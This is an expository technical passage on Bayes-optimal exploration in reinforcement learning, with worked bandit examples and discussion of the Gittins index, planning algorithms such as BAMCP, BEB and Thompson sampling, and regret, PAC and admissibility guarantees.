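Bellman's version of the problem is small enough to solve by hand if the agent has only a few pulls and doesn't discount. Suppose the known arm pays 1 with probability 0.6. The agent has a uniform prior over the other arm's unknown rate, so that arm's counts start at 1 and 1. After w wins and l losses, the agent expects the unknown arm to pay with probability (w + 1)/(w + l + 2).

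The table shows the decision tree for four pulls. Each row is a point the agent can reach by pulling the unknown arm every time. The last two columns give, for each arm, the expected total reward from the remaining pulls if the agent pulls that arm next and plays as well as possible afterwards.

| Results of the unknown arm | Pulls left | Chance that it pays next | Pull the unknown arm | Pull the known arm |
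|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 1/2 | **2.433** | 2.4 |
| Win | 3 | 2/3 | **2.067** | 1.967 |
| Loss | 3 | 1/3 | 1.533 | **1.8** |
| Win, win | 2 | 3/4 | **1.5** | 1.35 |
| Win, loss | 2 | 1/2 | 1.1 | **1.2** |
| Win, win, win | 1 | 4/5 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| Win, win, loss | 1 | 3/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent fills in the table from the bottom. For example, after one win, the unknown arm has a 2/3 chance of giving a reward of 1 and leading to a position worth 1.5, and a 1/3 chance of giving nothing and leading to a position worth 1.2. Pulling it is therefore worth 2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. At the top of the table, the same calculation gives 1/2 × (1 + 2.067) + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433. The agent should try the unknown arm first, keep pulling it after a win, and switch to the known arm after a loss.

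With fewer pulls, the experiment is not worthwhile:

| Pulls in total | Try the unknown arm first | Use the known arm throughout | Reward given up on the first pull | Gain from what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

The first pull of the unknown arm lowers the agent's expected reward on that pull from 0.6 to 0.5, however many pulls remain. But half the time the pull yields a reward, and the agent can then do better on its later pulls. With four pulls in total, the expected reward from the remaining three is then 2.067 instead of 1.8. Half of that difference is 0.133, which is more than the 0.1 lost on the first pull. More remaining pulls give the agent more chances to use what it learned. Pulling the known arm first and experimenting later doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing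 from the known arm and faces the same choice with one pull fewer.

Donald Berry proved in 1972 that, in the two-armed problem with a fixed number of pulls, if an arm was the best choice and pulling it produced a win, the agent should pull it again. Jacko notes that there is no matching rule that the agent should leave an arm after a loss. If the agent in the example had five pulls, it would continue with the unknown arm after two wins and a loss, because with two pulls left that arm would be worth 1.24 and the known one 1.2.

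### Exploration without a bonus

With four pulls, the agent chooses the arm with the lower expected payout, although its objective contains only reward. It explores because its plan includes its future choices, which can depend on what it learns.

An agent that plans with a fixed belief loses this motive. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes a common shortcut called the mean MDP, in which the agent averages the transition probabilities under its current belief and plans as if that average will never change. In the example, the agent treats the unknown arm as one that will always give a reward half the time. It therefore always picks the known arm and never gets the evidence that could lead it to switch, however many pulls it has. Duff and Barto report that Cozzolino and colleagues suggested a shortcut of this kind in 1965 and warned of the same problem, that a good policy may never be tried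 if it looks bad at first.

Many practical algorithms add a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states or trying unfamiliar actions. A fixed bonus for the unknown arm can't reproduce the Bayes-optimal choices in the example. If the bonus is above 0.1, an agent that uses the mean MDP will try the arm even on its last pull, when it can't use what it learns. If the bonus is below 0.1, it will never try the arm. The right bonus depends on the number of pulls left and on what the agent would do after each result, so calculating it exactly requires solving the original problem.

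Some bonuses also reward uncertainty that the agent can't reduce. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out that a bonus for prediction errors can keep drawing an agent to a noisy part of the environment that it already understands. They propose a bonus for information gain, which fades as the agent learns, and include it in their definition of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, although the standard definition has no such term. Even a bonus for information gain differs from the Bayes-optimal objective, because the agent may learn something that will never affect its decisions. A Bayes-optimal agent would not give up any reward to learn the colour of the machine's wiring, unless the colour helped it predict the payouts.

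Sometimes a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to sacrifice reward for information. Suppose one arm gives a reward 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A win on the left arm and a loss on the right arm are then equally strong evidence that the left arm is better. The agent learns the same amount from either arm, so it should pull the one that is more likely to give a reward. Jacko credits a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues with this result for any two rates that add up to 1.

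### The Gittins index

With several unknown arms, the tree has to include the agent's belief about each one. Ten arms with 100 possible beliefs each give 100¹⁰ combinations. In the 1970s, John Gittins and colleagues showed that in an important class of problems the agent can evaluate each arm separately.

Their method compares an unknown arm with a known one. In the last example but one, the known arm paid 0.6. The agent would be indifferent about trying the unknown arm if the known arm paid 0.556 with two pulls, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. The Gittins index is the corresponding break-even rate for an agent that discounts rewards and can go on pulling for ever. Duff and Barto give an equivalent formula:

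index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted rewards until stopping] / E[discounted time until stopping].

Discounted time counts the pulls before stopping as 1, γ, γ² and so on. Take an arm that either always pays 1 or never pays, with equal probability, and let γ be 0.9. The best rule is to stop if the first pull pays nothing and otherwise to keep pulling forever. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the expected discounted time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the index is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. An agent should therefore try this arm before one known to pay 1 on 90 per cent of pulls, even though the first pull has only a 50 per cent chance of paying.

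*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) states the general theorem. An agent has several independent processes and advances one of them at each step. This brings a reward and may change that process's state, while the others stay as they are. A policy is optimal if and only if it always advances a process with the highest index. In a bandit problem, each arm is a process whose state is the agent's belief about that arm. With ten arms and 100 possible beliefs about each, the agent needs at most 1,000 indices.

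The theorem also covers problems that don't look like bandits. In a version of an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent has a prize of 10 and can swap it for a better one if it finds one in either of two boxes, which cost 1 each to open. Box A contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one box, it should open A, because the expected gain is 1/2 × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1, compared with 1/5 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6 for B.

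The index of a box is the prize g at which an agent already holding g would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. For A, 1/2 × (14 − g) = 1, so g is 12. For B, 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1, so g is 13. The agent should therefore open B first, which gives an expected net payoff of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for opening A first. If the agent opened A first and found 14, B would no longer be worth opening, so it would miss the chance of 18. Opening B first avoids this, because the agent can still open A if B is empty.

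### Why the index does not solve every MDP

The theorem fails if the agent can choose how to advance a process. Suppose the agent may take a box without opening it. Taking A blind is worth 7 on average. If the agent has an alternative prize x between 0 and 14, opening A first is worth 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × x − 1 = 6 + x/2. The agent should take A blind if x is below 2, open A if x is between 2 and 12, and take the alternative without opening A if x is above 12. The best way to handle a box therefore depends on what the other boxes offer, which a single number for each box can't express. Scully and Terenin report that this version of the problem is NP-hard.

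Correlations between arms also break the theorem, because pulling one arm changes the agent's beliefs about the others. A fixed limit on the number of pulls breaks it too, because each pull leaves fewer pulls remaining for every arm, so even the arms that weren't pulled change. Jacko notes that with such a limit the index is only an approximation when both arms are unknown, though the approximation improves as the number of pulls grows.

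A general MDP usually violates the conditions too, because actions change where the agent is as well as what it knows. If a robot in a maze tries the door on its left, it moves away from the door on its right and may have to walk back to try that one, if it can get back at all. A bandit's arms, by contrast, stay available and unchanged while the agent pulls others. Duff and Barto describe bandits as the special case in which the hyper-state consists only of information. They propose using indices to approximate the solution of other MDPs. The next section describes more widely used approximations.

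### Settling for the worse arm

A Bayes-optimal agent can give up on the better of two arms for ever. Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.6 per pull, the other pays 1 with an unknown probability that has a uniform prior, and the agent pulls for ever with discount factor γ = 0.9. If the agent uses only the known arm, its expected return is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it tries the unknown arm once, then keeps it after a payout and goes back otherwise, its expected return is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.67 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.2, so it tries the unknown arm. If that pull pays nothing, the agent goes back to the known arm for good, even if the unknown arm is better.

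If the first pull fails, the agent never tries that arm again. The arm now has a 1/3 chance of paying on the next pull. Suppose that pull would also reveal the arm's exact rate. The agent could then choose the better arm from then on, which under its new belief would bring an average of 0.621 per pull. Even then, trying the arm again would be worth only 0.333 + 9 × 0.621 = 5.93, less than the 6 from staying with the known arm. The agent therefore returns to the known arm. It learns nothing more about the other arm, so its belief stays the same and it makes the same choice at every later step.

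When the agent gives up on the unknown arm, it still assigns a probability of 0.16 to that arm being better. If the arm succeeds 90 per cent of the time, there is a one-in-ten chance that the first pull fails, and the agent then gets an average of 0.3 less reward on every later pull. A more patient agent would accept more failures before giving up. But for any γ below 1, a long enough run of failures makes giving up the best choice, and any arm that sometimes fails can produce such a run.

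This outcome can occur even when the agent plans correctly and has a reasonable prior, which here was uniform and included the true rate. Finding the best arm in every environment the agent considers possible would sacrifice more reward on average than it gained. The average loss from the Bayes-optimal policy can be small. For two unknown arms with uniform priors and no discounting, Jacko calculated that this policy loses only about 5 successes in 3,000 trials compared with always using the better arm.

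Some theorists, in a tradition that goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, instead require the agent to identify the better arm with certainty in the long run. Jacko describes this as strictly prioritizing learning over the rewards earned along the way. To meet this requirement, the agent must pull both arms infinitely often, even when it is almost sure which one is worse.

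## Can a Bayes-optimal policy be computed?

If a task has finitely many states, actions and steps, an agent can find the Bayes-optimal policy by filling in a decision tree from the bottom, as in the four-pull example, but the tree soon becomes too large to fill in.

### Counting the beliefs

In a simple example, an MDP has two states, two actions, known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. The agent starts in the first state with a Dirichlet prior, so its belief consists of eight counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each step has four possible results, because either action can lead to either state. Histories with the same counts lead to the same hyper-state (the current state plus the belief), so there are fewer cases to consider.

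| Steps taken | Possible histories | Possible hyper-states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of hyper-states grows only polynomially. The degree of the polynomial depends on the size of the MDP. With S states and A actions there are S²A transition counts. These must add up to the number of steps, and the agent must leave each state about as often as it enters it, which reduces the degree to S²A − S. For the two-state MDP the degree is 6, so doubling a long horizon multiplies the number of hyper-states by about 64. For five states and two actions the degree is 45, and doubling the horizon multiplies the number by about 35 trillion.

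Discounting lets a planner ignore the distant future, but the remaining horizon can still be long. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 104 steps add less than 0.1 to the return.

### Hardness results

A cleverer algorithm might avoid listing all the beliefs, but it would still have limits. An unknown MDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent doesn't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that for POMDPs that run forever, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy exceeds a given expected return.

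These results don't automatically apply to unknown MDPs, which are a special case where the hidden part never changes, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. But a simple construction shows that unknown MDPs are hard too. Suppose an agent sets a row of switches on or off, one by one. Each candidate environment has a list of up to three settings, such as "switch 2 on, switch 5 off, switch 9 on". As soon as the agent makes any setting on the list, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

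An agent that knows the list can solve the task at once. But if many lists are equally likely, the expected return is the fraction of them that the agent's settings match. The Bayes-optimal policy has an expected return of 1 only if some combination of settings matches every list. Deciding whether such a combination exists is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so computing a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even when every candidate is deterministic and trivial to solve.

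Researchers therefore use approximations. They judge these against either the Bayes-optimal policy, which requires no more initial knowledge than the agent has, or the best policy for the true MDP, which the agent could follow from the start only if it already knew that MDP.

### Tree search with sampled models

Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, approximates the Bayes-optimal policy by exploring only part of the tree. It takes the current state, the history, a prior and a time limit, and repeats these steps until time runs out:

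1. Draw one MDP from the posterior.
2. Simulate an episode in that MDP. At each point already in the tree, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / Nₐ), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, Nₐ is the number of times the action was tried there, and c is a constant.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the episode with a simple default policy.
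4. Update the average return of every action taken in the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree, observes the real result and starts again.

Each branch of the tree ends up with the right posterior, even though the search never applies Bayes's rule inside the tree. In the two-armed example, the unknown arm's payout rate has a uniform prior. Half of the simulated first pulls pay out, and those that do tend to come from sampled models with high rates. The average rate among these models is 2/3, the same as the agent's estimate after a real payout. Simulations with different models share the same tree, so the search can't choose actions that depend on knowing which model is true.

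With a large enough c and unlimited simulations, BAMCP's estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error from cutting episodes short. No comparable guarantee holds for a fixed number of simulations, and the search can take a very long time to find a good plan hidden among bad ones. In tests on bandits, where the Gittins index gives the exact answer, BAMCP converged slowly when the two arms were almost equally good. In one such case, the better arm was worth 10.088 and the other 10.084, so a single mistake would lose little value.

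The same paper tested BAMCP on a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect. With up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP earned an average of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 671 for the best of three rival algorithms under the same limit. Sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation needed made BAMCP 35 times faster on this maze.

Hau and Abate extended BAMCP in 2026 to tasks such as visiting three places in order, by adding the agent's progress through the task to the search tree. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, their agent completed this task 99.8 per cent of the time after 75 training episodes. A method that learned without a model reached 99.5 per cent after 125 episodes, so the main gain was in learning speed. Ordinary BAMCP succeeded only 7.8 per cent of the time after 75 episodes, because it couldn't tell which places it had already visited. Without extra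 rewards for intermediate progress, the new agent succeeded only 5.7 per cent of the time after 75 episodes.

### Planning in the average model with a bonus

A cheaper approach is to plan in the mean MDP from the previous section, with a bonus for unfamiliar actions to make up for the missing value of learning. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). At every step, their agent solves the mean MDP with the reward

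R(s, a) + β / (1 + α₀(s, a))

where α₀(s, a) is the total of the agent's counts for that state and action, including those from the prior. It takes the best action, updates the counts and solves the problem again.

Kolter and Ng proved that with β = 2H², where H is the planning horizon, the bonus is always at least as large as the benefit the agent could gain from updating its beliefs. With high probability, the agent is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about

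S A H⁶ / ε²

steps, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. This guarantee is relative to the Bayes-optimal policy for the agent's current belief, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it PAC-BAMDP.

The guarantee is weak for short tasks. Even with one state, two actions, H = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows more than 800,000 bad steps. The theoretical bonus is also very large. In the two-armed example with H = 4, β would be 32 and the unknown arm's bonus would start at 32/3, or about 10.7, although four pulls can yield a total reward of at most 4. Designers use smaller bonuses and tune them to the task, but they lose the guarantee by doing so.

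Other algorithms use a bonus that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n after n tries. They explore more because they aim to match the best policy for the true MDP on all but a limited number of steps. Kolter and Ng proved that no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can guarantee this. Their counterexample has one arm with a known payout and another with a random payout that is slightly better on average. With probability at least 0.15, the agent permanently gives up on the better arm. Kolter and Ng point out that exact Bayes-optimal agents also lack the guarantee, for the same reason that the agent in the previous section could settle for the worse arm.

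The 2025 algorithm EUBRL, from Ma and Lee, also plans in the mean MDP but replaces part of the reward instead of adding to it:

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty

Here P is the current uncertainty divided by its maximum. Suppose the uncertainty after n tries is 1/√n, with a maximum of 1, and the estimated reward is 0.8. After one try, P is 1 and the estimate has no effect. After 100 tries, P is 0.1 and the agent plans with a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. An unreliable early estimate therefore has little influence, whereas BEB gives it full weight from the start.

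EUBRL uses a prior, but its guarantees compare it with the best policy for the true MDP. Ma and Lee prove that, for suitable priors, its regret after T steps grows roughly as √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is nearly the slowest growth any algorithm can guarantee for every MDP. EUBRL is therefore designed for low regret rather than to find the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the average model with one sampled from the posterior. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to MDPs, and later researchers called the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP, solves it and follows the resulting policy for that episode. It then updates the posterior and draws again. In Strens's version, as *Learning is planning* (2012) describes it, the agent draws a new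 model after a set number of steps.

Keeping the same model for a while lets the agent carry out long plans. If an agent in a corridor drew a new model at every step, it might turn back whenever the reward was at the opposite end in the new model.

In the two-armed example, one arm pays 0.6 on average and the other has a uniform prior. If each pull is an episode, the agent draws a rate for the unknown arm and pulls that arm if the rate is above 0.6. It therefore tries the unknown arm first with probability 0.4. This probability doesn't depend on how many pulls remain, so the agent may try the unknown arm even if it has only one pull, when it can't use what it learns and the known arm is better on average. After a payout from the unknown arm the probability rises to 0.64, and after a loss it falls to 0.16.

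| Pulls in total | Thompson sampling | Known arm throughout | Bayes-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.136 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.725 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.325 | 2.4 | 2.433 |

With up to four pulls, Thompson sampling does worse than ignoring the unknown arm. But as the number of pulls grows, both Thompson sampling and the undiscounted Bayes-optimal policy approach an average of 0.68 per pull, which is what an agent that knew the unknown arm's rate would earn.

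Thompson sampling explores because the models it draws vary, and it places no value on information. Suppose one of 100 buttons gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it, and the others give nothing. A sign identifies the right button, and reading it takes as long as one press. Every model the agent draws specifies which button gives the reward, so the sign is useless in that model and the agent never reads it. It tries the buttons one at a time and wastes 49.5 presses on average. Given enough time, a Bayes-optimal agent would read the sign first and lose only one press.

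The guarantees for Thompson sampling are bounds on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. Suppose there are K episodes of H steps each, so T = HK. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved that this regret grows at most as HS√(AT), ignoring logarithms. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced this to H√(SAT) for a restricted class of priors. When the transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of √(SAH³K) plus a term that hardly grows with K. Their bound holds for any prior, and for the hardest priors no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

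The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution. Their optimal returns are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret equals the expected difference between the agent's return in the sampled MDP and its return in the true one, under the same policy. This difference is large only if the two MDPs differ in the states the policy visits, and those visits provide data that reduce the mismatch.

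Goo and Hong had to account for linked errors in the sampled transition probabilities and the values that the agent plans with, because the probabilities determine the values. They compare both MDPs with the observed transition frequencies, which confines most of the difficulty to a term that becomes unimportant in long runs.

The Bayes-optimal policy for all K episodes minimises Bayesian regret, so it satisfies the same bound. But the bound provides little information about short runs. With five states, two actions and 1,000 episodes of ten steps, its two terms are about 3,200 and 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the largest possible regret is 10,000. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee is an average over the prior, so the agent may still learn slowly in some MDPs. Goo and Hong also assume that the agent can sample exactly from its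 posterior and solve each sampled MDP exactly.

### Results on small benchmarks

Ma and Lee compared several of these methods on two standard tasks. Chain has five states, two actions and random slips, and its largest reward is at the far end. Loop is deterministic and has two circular routes with different rewards. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 steps.

| Method | Aim | Chain | Loop |
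|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | Low regret in the true MDP | 3,473 | 395 |
| BEB | Bayes-optimal policy | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | Low regret | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean MDP without a bonus | Neither | 3,078 | 233 |
| BEETLE | Bayes-optimal policy | 1,754 | no result |

The bonuses clearly helped, especially on Loop. EUBRL's lead on Chain is less clear, because two other bonus methods scored 3,462 and 3,465, and EUBRL's standard error over 500 runs was 16. BEETLE, an older algorithm that works directly with the Bayes-adaptive MDP, scored lowest, so aiming for the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't guarantee a good approximation of it.

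Osband and Van Roy reported that Thompson sampling dramatically outperformed earlier algorithms based on optimism. But Thompson sampling scaled poorly in Ma and Lee's tests on DeepSea, a grid where the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the reward. Ma and Lee suspect that it drew new models too often and kept exploring unnecessarily when it had almost solved the task. None of these experiments measured how close a method came to the Bayes-optimal return.

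### Learning the belief with a neural network

The methods so far need a posterior that the agent can calculate or sample from, which is difficult if the observations are images, for example. Another option is to train a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns to update a belief. The collection of training tasks serves as the prior. In this setting, the agent may face a new MDP after each reset, whereas BEB's guarantee, as *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) points out, assumes that it continues to explore the same one.

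*VariBAD* (2019) trains one network to turn the history into a short list of means and variances, which serves as an approximate belief about the current task. During training, a second network predicts the task's rewards and transitions from this belief, which pushes the first network to record whatever distinguishes one task from another. A policy network receives the state and the belief and learns to maximise the return over several episodes of the same task. After training, the agent adapts to a new task by updating its belief, without changing the networks' weights.

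This method is meant to learn the Bayes-optimal policy, because the policy takes the belief as input and is trained to maximize reward over the whole period of learning. In a small grid with a hidden goal, its performance closely matched that of the Bayes-optimal policy. From the third episode, it also matched an agent that knew where the goal was. But neural network training can stop at a poor policy, and for most larger tasks nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal return to check the result.

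de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, add planning to this approach. At each decision, their agent simulates a set of possible futures, updating a separate belief in each. It repeatedly copies the promising futures and drops the others, and the policy network learns to imitate the resulting choices. They prove that an idealised version, which solves each stage of training exactly, converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. The practical version has no such guarantee.

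They tested it over 30 training runs on a grid with uncertain rewards and on finding the best point of an unknown function. On the grid, increasing the search from 8 simulated futures of one step to 32 futures of four steps clearly improved the agent. On the function task, going from 8 futures to 32 made it slightly worse, perhaps because the noisier search with 8 futures produced more varied training data. Performance levelled off early on both tasks and then declined slightly. The rival method without planning didn't learn at all in their set-up, which they say may be due to poor tuning. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which approach is better.

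## Why average over a prior instead of guarding against the worst case?

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return under a prior, but the axioms of rational choice don't determine the prior. A designer who doesn't trust any particular prior might prefer a policy that does tolerably well in every environment on a list. That goal can be made precise in several ways, which can lead to different policies.

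Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions in an environment that is either E1 or E2. The best action yields a return of 10 in E1 and 4 in E2. The agent's regret is the best return in the true environment minus the return it gets.

| Action | Return in E1 | Return in E2 | Average if E1 has probability 0.8 | Worst return | Regret in E1 | Regret in E2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
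| a | 10 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

An agent that maximises expected return with a prior of 0.8 on E1 chooses a. An agent that maximises its worst-case return chooses b, which guarantees 4. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret chooses c, whose return is never more than 2 below that of the best action. Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule from game theory into statistics in 1950, and Savage proposed the regret version a year later.

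Worst-case return is often too crude a criterion for choosing a learning agent's actions. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out that if the list of environments is unrestricted, the worst one is an environment in which every reward is 0. Adding it to the table would give all three actions a worst-case return of 0, so the rule could no longer rank them. Their worst-case regret would stay the same, because every action has a regret of 0 in that environment.

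### Regret and PAC guarantees

Much of reinforcement learning theory consists of worst-case guarantees rather than measures of how close an algorithm comes to the Bayes-optimal policy. Murphy describes the main quantity of interest in this literature as how regret, the total return lost over all episodes, grows over time. A bound on regret has to hold for every MDP of a given size.

The previous section gave √(H³SAK) as the growth rate of Thompson sampling's average regret over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. In the same setting, with rewards between 0 and 1, no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly. With ten steps, five states, two actions and a million episodes, and ignoring constants, the formula gives a total regret of 100,000, or 0.1 per episode out of a possible 10.

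Most algorithms that come close to this limit are optimistic, meaning that they add an exploration bonus large enough to keep each action's estimated value above its true value with high probability. The agent then either gets the return it estimated or collects data that lower the estimate. These large bonuses add a logarithmic factor to the bound. For one well-known algorithm, the factor is log K, where K is the number of episodes, or about 14 for a million episodes. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor for large K. Its bonus shrinks faster as the agent repeats an action, so some estimates fall below the true value, but the paper proves that these underestimates reduce the total return only slightly.

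This result concerns growth rates and does not provide a better algorithm for ordinary tasks. With Zamir and colleagues' constants, the bonus in the five-state example would exceed the largest possible return throughout all million episodes, so the agent would rate every action equally and learn nothing. They note that much smaller constants would probably work.

The other common guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, call an episode a mistake if the agent's policy has an expected return more than ε below the best. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Kolter and Ng's guarantee in the previous section has a similar form but compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy instead of the best policy for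 the true MDP. Some papers, such as *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), use "PAC bound" for the number of episodes an algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε.

Regret adds up an agent's losses, while PAC counts the episodes in which the loss exceeds ε. An agent that loses 1 unit in each of 100 episodes has the same regret as an agent that loses 0.1 units in each of 1,000. If ε is 0.2, the first agent has made 100 mistakes and the second has made none. The difference matters in medicine, where a few severe complications are not equivalent to many minor side effects. Low regret still allows infinitely many severe mistakes, as long as they become rare, and a PAC guarantee allows the agent to lose ε/2 in every episode forever.

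Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both satisfy a PAC guarantee for small ε and keep its expected regret growing more slowly than time on every two-armed bandit. Suppose the left arm gives a reward on 60 per cent of pulls and the right arm on 50 per cent. To satisfy the PAC guarantee, the agent must, with high probability, stop pulling the right arm after a limited number of tries. But if the right arm actually gives a reward on 70 per cent of pulls, those tries could by bad luck produce the same results. The agent would then abandon the better arm and lose 0.1 in expected reward on every later pull. The discounting Bayes-optimal agent from an earlier section can also give up on the better arm after bad luck, so its worst-case regret also grows in proportion to time.

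Dann and colleagues avoid the conflict by replacing expected regret with a bound that may fail with probability δ. Their Uniform-PAC criterion limits the number of mistakes for all values of ε at once. With high probability, an algorithm that meets it converges to an optimal policy and, if the limits are tight enough, has low regret.

### Irreversible mistakes

Worst-case guarantees can be impossible or misleading unless the agent starts afresh in every episode, which lets it recover from any mistake. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) discusses an environment with two actions, where one leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum. If the agent can't know which is which, its best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin. With rewards of 1 and 0, it loses half the available reward on average, however long it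 runs.

A bound on the number of mistakes does not reflect this loss, because after the wrong choice all actions are equally bad and no later action counts as a mistake. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent could achieve perfect behaviour from then on by destroying itself.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* about agents that must eventually act as well as their situation allows in every candidate environment. Such an agent has to investigate every possible trap in case it hides treasure, so it is certain to fall into any trap that is real. A Bayes-optimal agent can leave a possible trap alone if it considers treasure improbable enough, though it has no guarantee of being right.

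### The complete class theorem

Worst-case rules can choose the same actions as Bayesian averaging. If E1 has probability p, the three actions in the table have average returns of 10p for a, 4 for b and 2 + 6p for c. Action b is best when p is below 1/3, c is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and a is best above 1/2. Someone who chooses b out of caution therefore acts like a Bayesian who gives E1 a probability of, say, 0.2, and someone who chooses c acts like one who gives it 0.4.

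A fourth action that returned 5 in E1 and 3 in E2 would not be best under any prior. None of a, b or c alone does at least as well in both environments, but a coin toss between b and c returns an average of 6 in E1 and 3 in E2, so the fourth action is inadmissible.

Wald's complete class theorem, which came up briefly in an earlier section, generalises this example. In the finite case, Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state it in two parts:

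- Every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.
- Every policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives each environment a positive probability is admissible.

The proof uses a flat surface to separate convex sets, as Sunehag and Hutter's derivation of probabilities did. Each point represents a policy, and its coordinates are the policy's returns in the different environments. The set of these points is convex because the agent can randomise. If a policy is admissible, a flat surface through its point separates the set from the region of points that would improve on the policy, and the surface's coefficients give the prior. For action c, one such surface is the line 0.4x + 0.6y = 4.4. Actions a and b both lie below this line, since 0.4x + 0.6y equals 4 for each.

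Conversely, if a policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every environment some weight, no other policy can do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, because such a policy would have a higher average. If the prior rules out an environment, a Bayes-optimal policy can be wasteful there. For example, an agent certain of E1 would be indifferent between a and an action that returned 10 in E1 and 1 in E2.

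The theorem needs more conditions when there are infinitely many environments. One of Wald's versions assumes that the environments form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, that the losses and the probabilities of the data vary continuously across that set, that the set of actions satisfies a similar compactness condition, and that every prior has a unique best policy.

Simple problems can violate these conditions. Suppose a statistician measures an unknown number once, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and wants a small expected squared error. Reporting the measurement is admissible, but it is not optimal for any prior. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 99, for example, the best estimate is 0.99 times the measurement. Wider priors bring the factor closer to 1 without reaching it. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) therefore states the general theorem for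 rules that are Bayes-optimal or limits of Bayes-optimal rules. Such a limit can be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for reporting the measurements when the statistician estimates at least three unknown numbers at once.

Duanmu and Roy show that if priors can use infinitely small probabilities, a rule is optimal under some prior, up to an infinitely small error, exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every environment. This equivalence can fail with ordinary priors.

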